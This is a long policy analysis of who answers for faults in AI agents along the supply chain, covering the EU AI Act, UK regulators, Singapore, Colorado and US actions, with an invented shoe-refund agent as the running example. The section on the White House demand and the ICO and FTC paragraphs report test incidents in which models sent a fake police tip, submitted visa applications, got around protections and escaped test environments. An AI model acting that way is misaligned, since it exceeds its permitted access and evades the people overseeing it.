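With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. Below 0.375, the producer earns more by investing as before. A minimum above 0.5 cannot reduce safety unless it is so strict that a company withdraws. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful range exists under four conditions: the rule applies only to the specialist, it requires less than the unregulated level of safety, both companies receive some of the revenue, and their costs rise with the square of their investment. The range tends to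 be wider when the producer receives a larger share of the revenue.

Regulating both companies can make both better off. If the producer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. A promise to do this would not have been enough, because the specialist would have gained by investing less once the producer had done its part. The rule holds both to a bargain they would have liked to make, much as the defined duties did for testing and monitoring.

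Tsoy's model does not produce this backfiring. He attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of a detailed account of competition and bargaining. The models also differ in how a downstream company responds when the developer does less. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives. In Tsoy's, firms that invest in safety bring the product up to the level they prefer, making up for whatever the provider leaves out. A required minimum below that level changes nothing, and a higher one increases safety unless it is so strict that firms give up the technology.

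The choice of model depends on how application builders work. A software firm that runs a fixed set of tests before each release behaves like the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model, while one that keeps testing until errors fall below a target behaves like the firms in Tsoy's model. Small builders with fixed budgets may be closer to the specialist, and if so, a lenient rule for them alone would be risky.

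### Evidence from practice

It is unclear whether anyone has measured how liability affects care in real AI supply chains. Tsoy's work and that of Laufer and colleagues are theoretical, and Nguyen and colleagues used invented cases. Measuring the effect would require comparing places or periods with different rules, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately decided who is liable for failures in each part of an agent.

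The closest evidence comes from driving, another activity in which both sides can prevent an accident. Shavell lists several empirical studies of liability and car accidents, but he suspects that the threat of a lawsuit makes drivers only slightly more careful, because they already fear injury and prosecution. A model developer is in no physical danger when a customer's agent fails, so liability could affect its level of care more than a driver's.

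## How does the EU AI Act divide the duties?

The European Union's AI Act resembles the rule of defined duties that led both companies in the invented example to take care. It sets out each party's duties in advance, with fines for breaching them. However, most of these duties depend on what an AI system is for. The developer of a general-purpose model has some duties whatever its customers build, but an application builder or a deployer has few unless the system is high-risk. High-risk purposes include hiring, education and law enforcement.

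Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems and specified what one company must give another that takes over responsibility for a system.

### What a model developer owes

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The developer must also give application builders who intend to use the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act, though the developer may protect its trade secrets.

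In the refund agent's case, the developer would owe this information to the software firm. If the developer knew that its new model repeats a request when a tool is slow to respond, it should probably have mentioned this as a limitation. The retailer did not build the agent, so Article 53 gives it no right to the information.

Article 53 requires the developer to keep the information up to date, but not to give notice before an update takes effect. In draft guidelines from 2025, the Commission proposed that a developer revise its existing documents for a new version of a model and write separate ones for a distinct new model, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The refund agent's developer could apparently have complied by revising its documents on the night of the update, leaving the software firm no time to test.

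Developers need not document a model or inform builders about it if they release its weights under a free and open-source licence and publish its architecture and information on how to use it. A builder that downloads such a model may have to run its own tests to discover the model's limits. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as risk that comes from a model's most powerful capabilities, significantly affects the Union's market and can spread widely along the value chain.

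The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out four further duties that have applied since August 2025 to developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also protect the model against cyberattack, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. These duties go beyond Article 53, which mainly requires developers to describe their models. Double charges at a shoe shop would be very unlikely to count as a systemic risk, so neither article would require the developer to change the model in response.

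### When changing a model makes a firm its provider

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a software firm that further trains someone else's model to suit its own product becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only in exceptional cases. Schnurr explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, that the further training has to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

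As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a firm as the provider of the modified model if its own training uses more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original. If the developer used 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. A firm that cannot learn or estimate the original figure uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. Training a model on a few thousand old refund decisions would take a tiny fraction of these amounts, so the software firm would remain an application builder.

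The computing-power test is simple, and it spares small firms from documenting a model they barely changed. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a firm can remove much of a model's safety training with little computation and stay far below the threshold. Any other duties the firm has under the Act then depend mainly on the system it builds.

### What the provider and deployer of a high-risk system owe

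The provider of a high-risk system, usually the application builder, has most of the duties. In Schnurr's summary, the provider must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It must show that it meets them in a "conformity assessment" before the system goes on the market, and afterwards it must monitor the system according to a written plan.

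The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties, which largely involve following the provider's directions. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions even when monitoring the system, and the people who oversee it need competence, training, authority and support. An employer must tell its workers before using such a system on them. People have a right to know when a deployer uses one to help make decisions about them.

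The Act limits two of the deployer's duties to what the deployer controls. A deployer is responsible for the quality of the input data only as far as it controls that data, and it must keep the system's logs for at least six months only if it controls them. This fits the principle that knowledge and control should go together. The duty to monitor has a weakness, because it depends on the quality of the provider's instructions. If the provider tells a shop to watch for error messages but does not mention patterns among rejected applicants, the shop could follow the instructions faithfully and miss discrimination.

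### How another company becomes the provider

The provider's role can pass to another company after the sale. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives three ways in which a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system. In this case, a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to the system, which remains high-risk.
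- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, which may be a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then also uses the system to assess employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a tool that analyses applicants' videos. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification, so the retailer would become the provider.

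Schnurr finds smaller changes harder to classify. The personnel department might retrain the system on last year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page the vendor supplied. Either could change which applicants get an interview, even though the retailer has added no new function. The vendor might also replace the underlying model with a newer one, as happened to the refund agent.

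A provider can avoid some of these disputes by covering likely changes in its first assessment. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice because the breadth of that assessment affects who pays for later ones. A broad assessment costs the provider more at the start but leaves its customers free to adjust the system.

When the role passes to another company, the first provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it has to cooperate with the new one. The 2026 amendment lists what this includes, where relevant:

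- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The first provider has none of these duties if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The exemption is reasonable for a firm that never wanted its shopping assistant to judge job applicants. But if every software firm adds the same sentence to its terms, the new duty to hand over information will rarely apply. Schnurr asks for guidance on where the restriction must appear and whether the firm also needs technical safeguards to enforce it.

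Article 25 also covers suppliers. When a third party supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system, it and the system's provider must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplied items covered. Tool suppliers, whose position Gardhouse and colleagues called the thorniest, therefore have at least one duty under the Act when their tools form part of a high-risk system.

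However, the Act only requires the companies to reach an agreement, and they settle most of the details themselves. A small software firm has little bargaining power over a large model developer. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but nobody has to use them. Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need an agreement, but developers of open general-purpose models do. It is hard to see how such a developer could sign one with everyone who downloads its model.

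Agents that choose their own tools create another difficulty. An agent might call a translation service that its provider doesn't know about and has no agreement with. The simplest way to comply would be to restrict the agent to approved tools, but this would make it less flexible.

### What must happen after a fault

If a deployer has reason to think that using a high-risk system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay.

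According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers. If the system poses a risk of the kind just described, the provider must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the risk, and inform the authorities. This division matches what each party can do in practice.

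A separate rule covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the provider must report an incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline is 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and two if it is widespread or has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report before it finishes investigating.

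A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. The Commission published draft guidance on incidents in September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that, under this draft, a provider counts as out of reach if it has not answered within 24 hours.

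The authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, and must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident. Reports about different companies' agents will therefore all reach the Commission, which is part of what Gardhouse and colleagues wanted. But the Commission will learn only about serious incidents involving high-risk systems, so it may miss many small faults that agents cause together.

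The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The exceptions include AI systems in certain regulated products, systems for critical infrastructure and some systems that banks or the police provide. Providers of the systems under the AI Office's sole responsibility now report serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the text that became law.

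One supervisor can then examine the model and the system together, without having to decide which was at fault. It can order a company to preserve its data and give access to its systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the company refuses. If an outside firm builds a system on the same model, a national authority supervises the system and the Commission supervises the model. Supervision of the refund agent is split this way, as it would be for most agents that small firms build.

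None of these articles requires anyone to remedy the effects on the people concerned. A provider can correct a hiring system without anyone reconsidering the applicants it wrongly rejected. The Act leaves compensation largely to other laws, including those on product liability.

### The refund agent and the job applicants

The refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, because buying, exchanging and returning shoes are not among the Act's high-risk purposes. But the retailer might decide to use the agent to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk purpose. Alternatively, the software firm could produce a hiring version and sell it to the retailer. The table shows who would have each duty under the Act once the high-risk rules apply.

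| Duty | Refund agent | Hiring version that the software firm sells | Refund agent that the retailer moves to hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the system before use | Nobody | Software firm | Retailer |
| Monitor the system in use | Nobody | Retailer and software firm | Retailer |
| Suspend it if it poses a risk | Nobody | Retailer | Retailer |
| Correct the fault | Nobody | Software firm | Retailer, perhaps with the software firm's help |
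| Report a serious incident | Nobody | Software firm, or the retailer if it cannot reach the firm | Retailer |

The Act does have some rules that apply to the refund agent. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*). This duty would fall on the software firm. Both the firm and the retailer must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the amended rule does not require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

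But the Act doesn't require anyone to notice that customers are paying twice or to turn off the agent's access to their cards. The retailer owes refunds under other laws and its contracts of sale. So the Act does little to solve the problem of many hands in this case.

The duties are quite different when the agent is used for hiring. Suppose a model update leads the agent to mark down applicants with employment gaps, which mainly affects women returning from parental leave. On a Monday, the shop's manager notices that the latest shortlist contains only men. The retailer must suspend the agent and inform the software firm and the authority. The firm must investigate with the retailer, correct or disable the agent, and tell the other shops that use it. If the rankings broke discrimination law, this would probably count as a serious incident, and the firm would have 15 days to report it. If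 the firm has not answered the retailer by Tuesday, the retailer must report the incident under the draft guidance.

The software firm may be unable to correct the model. Article 20 does not mention the model developer, so whether the developer must help depends mainly on its written agreement with the firm. A careful firm would ask for advance notice of updates and the right to keep using the old model for a time. Without these terms, the firm may have to take the agent off the market until the developer acts, because the firm is still responsible for correcting a non-compliant system.

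If the retailer decides on its own to use the refund agent for hiring, it becomes the agent's provider and remains its deployer. It would then have to carry out a conformity assessment of software it did not write. The software firm must tell the retailer about known weaknesses, such as the agent's tendency to read policies very literally, and give it access for testing. The firm would have neither duty if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

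When the manager then finds the all-male shortlist, the shop is both the deployer that should flag the problem and the provider that should respond. It can switch the agent off and report the incident, but it cannot correct the software firm's code. Because the shop holds both roles, nobody outside it has a duty to check how it handled the complaint. Losing this check does less harm if the company can correct its own product, as a large developer can.

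An agent can end up being used for hiring without anyone deciding to use it that way. Schnurr describes staff who use a general-purpose assistant to summarise applicants' CVs and then rank the applicants themselves. He finds it unclear whether this makes their employer the provider of a high-risk system. Agents make the question harder. If a manager tells the shop's agent to "sort out staffing for Christmas", it might read the applications and discard half of them. Schnurr argues that Article 25 fits such cases poorly because the agent's purpose emerges from its own behaviour rather than from anyone's decision to deploy it for hiring.

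### When the duties apply

Companies do not yet have to meet the high-risk duties. The rules for providers and deployers of systems with a listed high-risk purpose, such as hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union postponed both sets of rules because technical standards and guidance were late and governments were slow to set up national authorities, according to the preamble to the amending regulation.

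The change of dates makes it unclear when the rule on reporting serious incidents takes effect. The rule is in a different chapter from the ones that the Union expressly postponed, and some copies of the Act still show its original start date of August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates for incident reporting too.

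Some systems will have longer to comply. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it may generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A firm could therefore release a hiring agent in November 2027 and avoid its first conformity assessment for as long as it made no significant change to the design. Few firms will leave an agent unchanged for long, but the exemption gives them a reason to delay improvements. The preamble does not say whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

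The Commission must still explain how several of these rules work. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 96* shows that it must issue guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. The 2026 amendment added deployers' duties to the topics the guidelines must cover. The Act sets no deadline for any of these guidelines. In June 2026, Schnurr described those on the value chain and on modification as forthcoming. The Commission had already published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk by then.

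### Gaps between the companies

The amended Article 25 partly addresses Gardhouse and colleagues' complaint about relying on assurances from companies further up the chain, since a new provider can now ask for information about known failures and access to test the system. But these rights mainly help a company assess an agent before use. They do not clearly give it the live information or override power that Gardhouse and colleagues consider necessary. They also arise only when a system becomes high-risk or another company takes over a high-risk one.

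Schnurr identifies a simpler problem, which is that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The software firm may not learn that its refund agent now ranks job applicants, and then it could not warn the shop about weaknesses that matter only in hiring. Schnurr doubts that a provider with many customers could find out for itself. The new provider could easily send a short notice, and the original provider could then prepare its documents before anything went wrong.

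The two duties to assist are also hard to reconcile. A firm that has ruled out high-risk uses need not cooperate with a new provider. But the rule on written agreements has no such exemption and covers anyone who supplies a system that forms part of a high-risk one. Schnurr therefore finds it unclear whether the software firm would still have to negotiate an agreement with a shop that had ignored its restriction.

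An update to one AI system can make another work less well, even if no company breaks a rule. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses that score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide when to alert the ward. The first vendor then releases an update, already planned for in its assessment, that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The ward alarms may now work less well because their maker tested them with the old scores. No vendor has substantially modified its own system, so the Act's usual trigger for a new assessment may not apply.

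The same could happen to agents that call one another. If the duty is only to assess each product separately, such faults will be missed unless somebody also tests the products together. The hospital is the obvious choice to do this because it knows which systems it has connected, but it would need a warning before each update.

To make the rules more predictable, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office publish examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as the EU's medical device authorities have done for software. Routine updates would normally not count. The AI Office could also consider checking periodically whether many small updates had added up to a substantial one, so that a company could not avoid a new assessment by splitting a large change into small steps. Schnurr is wary of relying on numerical thresholds because they could favour particular technologies, a problem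 he and two co-authors discussed in a 2025 paper for CERRE.

These proposals would generally reduce the burden on companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all CERRE members, supported or contributed to the series that includes Schnurr's paper, though he is solely responsible for its conclusions. His examples of unclear rules are valid regardless of who supported the work.

### Should the roles be fixed?

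Schnurr fears that a low threshold for what counts as changing a system's purpose would turn many deployers into providers. A more radical solution than his would be to set the roles permanently when a company sells an agent. The seller would always be the provider and its customers deployers, whatever the customers did with the agent.

Fixed roles would avoid much duplicated work. If 300 shops each repurposed the same refund agent for hiring, and a conformity assessment cost €20,000, they would spend €6 million in total assessing nearly identical systems without knowing the code. The software firm might assess the agent once for €200,000. It would also keep the duty to correct the agent, which it can do far better than a shop can. A rejected applicant or an authority would always know which company to ask.

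Fixed roles would also prevent the provider's role from passing back and forth between the two companies. Under the present wording, the shop becomes the provider when it starts using the agent for hiring. If the software firm later makes an unforeseen change that affects compliance, the firm could become the provider again under Article 25. The two companies might disagree about whether the change was substantial, and meanwhile each could expect the other to investigate a fault.

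The objection is that the software firm never chose to enter the hiring business. It would have to pay for assessing a use it might not know about, and could protect itself only by monitoring its customers or by blocking anything that looked like a CV. A shop would also have less reason to think carefully before giving its agent a new job, since another company would bear most of the consequences. Article 25 puts the duty on the party that decided on the new use, which is a good reason not to fix the roles completely.

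Much of the duplication can be avoided without fixed roles. The software firm can already assess a hiring version once and sell it to all 300 shops, which would remain deployers as long as they used it as intended. For shops that insist on adapting the refund agent themselves, the AI Office could adopt a rule from the "Blue Guide", the Commission's general guide to product law. Under that rule, Schnurr explains, a company that substantially modifies a product need not repeat tests on aspects the modification does not affect. A shop could then reuse the software firm's tests of how accurately the agent reads documents and pay only for new tests of how it ranks applicants. But the shop would first have to obtain the old tests, and the software firm could refuse to hand them over if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

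## Do regulators elsewhere look first to the deployer?

Most of the AI Act's duties do not apply to the refund agent, but UK consumer law does. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

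The CMA expects a business to set up its agent so that it respects customers' rights, test it before use, monitor it, and act quickly when something goes wrong. Speed matters most when the agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. In one CMA example, an agent that processes refunds does not always apply the shop's extended returns period. Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, and the business should then quickly refine the prompts and workflows.

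RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding, but the consumer law it covers is. A business that breaks that law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

The shoe retailer would therefore have most of the duties that the AI Act leaves unassigned. It could carry out many of them, since it can compare refusals with its own policy. But the instruction to be very strict about returns belongs to the software firm, so the retailer might have to ask the firm to change it. The CMA suggests businesses use the guidance in discussions with their suppliers, but it does not excuse a business whose supplier is slow to help.

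Cybersecurity agencies in the United States and allied countries have also issued guidance for organisations that adopt agents. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI* lists the recommended practices: giving agents as little access as possible, introducing them in phases, monitoring them rigorously and requiring human approval for high-risk actions.

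### Agents that work for consumers

Looking first to the deployer works less well when the person using the agent is a consumer. Four UK regulators that work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) discussed such "personal AI agents" in a joint statement on 30 October 2026. They are the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (ICO), which oversees data protection, and the communications regulator Ofcom.

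The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the statement as explaining how existing law applies to personal agents and how the four regulators will cooperate. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, takes its message to be that the law still applies to agents, especially to the companies that offer them to consumers. That puts the emphasis on the seller. A consumer who asks an agent to book a holiday has put it to use, but has no staff or compliance department to supervise it.

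The regulators followed the statement with a letter to ministers on 16 November, setting out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". A week later, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

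The ICO has also addressed both deployers and developers. It warned companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data when the AI they use acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). It has also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about tests in which agents reportedly got around protections and reached outside systems. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, stresses that these are enquiries and that the ICO has not found anyone in breach.

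UK regulators tend to start with the business that deals with the public. For the refund agent that business is the deployer, but for a personal agent it may be the application builder or even the model developer.

### Singapore and Colorado

Under Singapore's voluntary framework, the deployer organises the chain. The Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 for organisations that build or buy agents. It has four parts: assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help end users use agents responsibly.

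Under the second part, the organisation allocates tasks among its own leaders, product teams, security staff and users. It also sets expectations for outside parties such as model developers and agent suppliers, including through contracts. If the shoe retailer followed this advice, it would have to ask who will announce a model change and who can switch the agent off, but the framework gives it no power to make a supplier agree.

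A 2024 Colorado act required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Developers had to give deployers documentation, while deployers had to run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact. The legislature postponed the act before it took effect, and in May 2026 passed a narrower replacement that is due to take effect in January 2027.

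The replacement keeps part of the division of duties. Developers still have to document their systems for deployers, and deployers still have to deal with the people affected. Like the AI Act's high-risk rules, it covers important decisions such as hiring and lending, so it would do little to help a customer who paid twice for shoes.

### The case for the deployer

A deployer chooses to use an agent. The shoe retailer could have kept human clerks, bought a simpler program or let the agent answer questions but not handle money. Only the retailer could make that choice, and it expected to save on wages by using the agent.

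Data protection law holds an organisation responsible for its choice to use an agent. As Reed and colleagues explain, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must be able to show that it follows the rules. Letting an agent handle the data is itself a decision about how to process it, so the organisation cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent made the later choices.

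The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It then recovered money from them as debts, which did serious and lasting damage. The tax authority similarly argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence and held that an organisation that deploys such a system and acts on its output is responsible for doing so.

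The deployer also knows the setting, such as a shop's returns policy or which of a hospital's patients cannot wait. It is also easy to find. A customer has the shop's name on the receipt but may never learn who built the agent, let alone who trained the model. A financial regulator already knows the banks it supervises and can demand records from them.

Perhaps the best argument for deployer-first rules is that they stop a business from shedding responsibility by replacing staff with an agent. A shop has to put it right when a clerk charges a customer twice. If the shop had a lighter duty when an agent made the same mistake, customers would lose protection because of a decision they had no say in. The rules work without anyone having to investigate the supply chain, and the shop can still pursue its suppliers afterwards.

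### What the deployer may not know

Reed and colleagues accept that a firm should answer for its agents. But they object that rules on online content, data protection and financial services all assume the firm can foresee and control the risks of its own activity. When the risks come from a supplier's model, the firm may be unable to do either.

This assumption looks weakest when agents are compared with employees. An agent imitates reasoning about causes and may mistake a coincidence for a cause. It may also take certain risks more readily than the firm using it would, and the firm may find this hard to detect or change. A manager can ask a clerk why she refused a refund, but cannot rely on an agent's answer. An agent's behaviour can also change overnight when the developer updates its model, as happened with the refund agent, while a clerk's rarely changes so suddenly.

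Rules aimed at deployers can also fail to cover the source of a fault. Reed and colleagues give the example of Ofcom's investigation of the social network X over illegal AI-generated images. Ofcom could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of its users seeing such images, but its powers did not cover the creation of images by the standalone Grok service.

Supervising firms one at a time can also hide a fault they share. Suppose 300 shops use the same model, and an update makes each shop's agent refuse four valid refunds a week. Each manager sees a few complaints, which may look like ordinary mistakes, while customers lose 1,200 refunds a week in total. Reed and colleagues are especially worried about the financial version, in which agents built on similar models adopt similar strategies and move a market together without any agreement between firms.

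A deployer may even have a reason not to monitor its AI system carefully, because monitoring creates a record of what the firm knew, and monitoring required by one regulator can produce evidence for another. If a bank finds bias through monitoring that the FCA requires, the same finding could show breaches of financial rules, data protection law and the AI Act. Reed and colleagues conclude that firms will naturally prefer not to know about a harm when they would learn of it too late to prevent it but in time for that knowledge to establish their responsibility.

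The CMA warns that a business may break the law if it does not check whether its supplier has trained the agent properly, or if it is slow to deal with a problem. Not knowing about a problem therefore does not excuse a failure to check, though a business that never checks may still be harder to catch.

The deployer's burden is also lighter in practice than the strictest rules suggest. Regulators often treat a firm more gently if it followed their guidance, and find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. Reed and colleagues think the combined effect is a standard of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

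Their objection is stronger for some duties than for others. The retailer cannot correct the model, but it can stop an agent from charging cards without approval. Reed and colleagues themselves argue that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards is not enough, and that the firm must set technical limits on what the agent can do. A deployer that skipped this step could not fairly use the opacity of machine learning as an excuse.

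### Bringing suppliers under the rules

Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible, so their proposals for the developers and builders behind it would supplement the deployer's duties more than replace them.

The mildest proposal works through contracts, and the FCA already has a model for it. When a financial firm outsources certain functions, the FCA expects it to make sure that its supplier will:

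- disclose any development that may materially affect its ability to do the work properly and lawfully
- cooperate with the regulator
- give the firm, its auditors and the regulator the access they need to data and premises

Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial customers, which brought them indirectly under the FCA's rules. One bank alone might not have got such terms, but a supplier that wants to sell to any bank has to consider a demand that every bank must make. If shops had a similar duty, the software firm would probably have had to tell the retailer about the new model. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of agents to resist, however, because the main risk is conduct that the suppliers cannot predict either.

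A stronger option is to regulate the supplier directly. Since 2025, the UK Treasury has been able to designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must then assess itself every year, carry out scenario tests, rehearse its response to incidents and undergo an annual review. Reed and colleagues expect all the major model developers to become candidates for designation once financial firms depend on their models.

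This would not cover the small software firm, because its collapse would not destabilize the financial system. The regime is also designed for disruption, so it is better suited to a model that fails outright than to one that keeps running but wrongly refuses people. Many of the developers are foreign, and their governments may object. If every country extended its own rules like this, a developer could face dozens of overlapping and contradictory demands. Reed and colleagues consider this problem less serious in finance, where regulators coordinate closely, than for online content, where national rules differ sharply.

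They also propose a provisional standard: an agent should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. A regulator could then ask experienced shop staff whether a competent clerk would have refused the refund. This standard preserves customers' existing level of protection, and the deployer already understands it. It is less suited to judging a developer, because the developer's model may do well in most shops and badly in one.

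Finally, reviewers would have to oversee the agent while it is running. They would need live access to logs and test results, a clear way to raise problems and possibly the authority to suspend the agent. Reed and colleagues expect other AI systems to do most of this work, because people could not keep up. The Mills Review, a 2026 study for the FCA, recommended that the FCA develop such a system, partly to spot faults that affect many firms at once.

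Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the project behind these proposals. The proposals leave customers primarily responsible, which suits a supplier, but they also give suppliers new duties, so the funding does not obviously explain the conclusions. A greater limitation is that Reed and colleagues rely on legal analysis and do not measure how often deployers lacked the information they needed, or whether the FCA's outsourcing rules led to fewer failures.

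### A White House demand to AI companies

In October 2026, the US government's new Super Intelligence Force, a White House group, addressed AI companies instead, telling them to report incidents involving their models and to repair any harm. The group said it would not tolerate late notice, inadequate correction or "a failure to take responsibility" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

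The incidents behind the demand occurred in a developer's own tests. Anthropic had disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) adds that, according to a State Department spokesman, a model under test had submitted visa applications. Anthropic was running its own models, so even a regulator that always started with the deployer would have gone to Anthropic.

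The demand is therefore weaker evidence of a developer-first approach than it appears. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But Stanciuc reports that when a business uses another company's model, it remains unclear which of the two is to blame.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, once opposed penalising the maker of the writing tool Rytr merely because customers could use it to produce fake reviews. The FTC later withdrew its order against the company. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson now says existing law covers what companies' agents do, and that the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their test environments. These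 positions are compatible if a company answers for the agents it runs itself but not for everything its customers might do with its product.

The White House demand probably has no legal force of its own. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) call it a "mandate" in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, and AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) describes reporting as mandatory for all AI companies. But AiSeek also says that the administration has not specified enforcement methods or penalties. A White House group cannot create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one, and needs a statute, a contract or an agency with powers of its own.

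The FTC has such powers. Zweifel-Keegan points out that it can enforce public commitments like those leading developers made at the White House in September 2026. A developer that publicly promised to report incidents and then concealed one might face FTC enforcement, even if the October demand did not bind it.

The Super Intelligence Force later urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This addresses the preference for ignorance that worries Reed and colleagues, since a company loses less by finding a fault if reporting it reduces the penalty. The same approach could work for deployers. A shop that promptly reported double charges might receive a smaller fine, provided it still had to repay its customers.

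## What can a contract transfer, and what can it not?

If the shoe retailer repays its customers, it will want its suppliers to share the cost. Whether they must depends largely on contracts the companies signed before anything went wrong. The retailer has a contract with the software firm, which has one with the model developer. The customers have a contract of sale with the retailer, but usually none with the other companies.

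Firms can generally use a contract to move a cost from one to another, for example by making the software firm reimburse the retailer for handling complaints about double charges. They can also generally assign a task, such as testing each new model on the shop's past returns. But they cannot end a duty to a person who never signed. For instance, an agreement between the developer and the software firm cannot stop the shop's customers from suing either of them.

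### Standard terms for businesses

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to companies that build on its models. OpenAI's business customers accept its May 2025 services agreement and its *Service terms* (2026), which add rules for agents. The agreement still excluded indirect losses in August 2026, when ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, captured a copy. Customers of Grok Bot, an agent from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), accept Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* on top of a main agreement. Cursor, which makes coding tools, joined SpaceXSI in August 2026.

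| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Cursor (Grok Bot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None ("as is") | The service will largely match its documentation, but is otherwise "as is" | None ("as is") |
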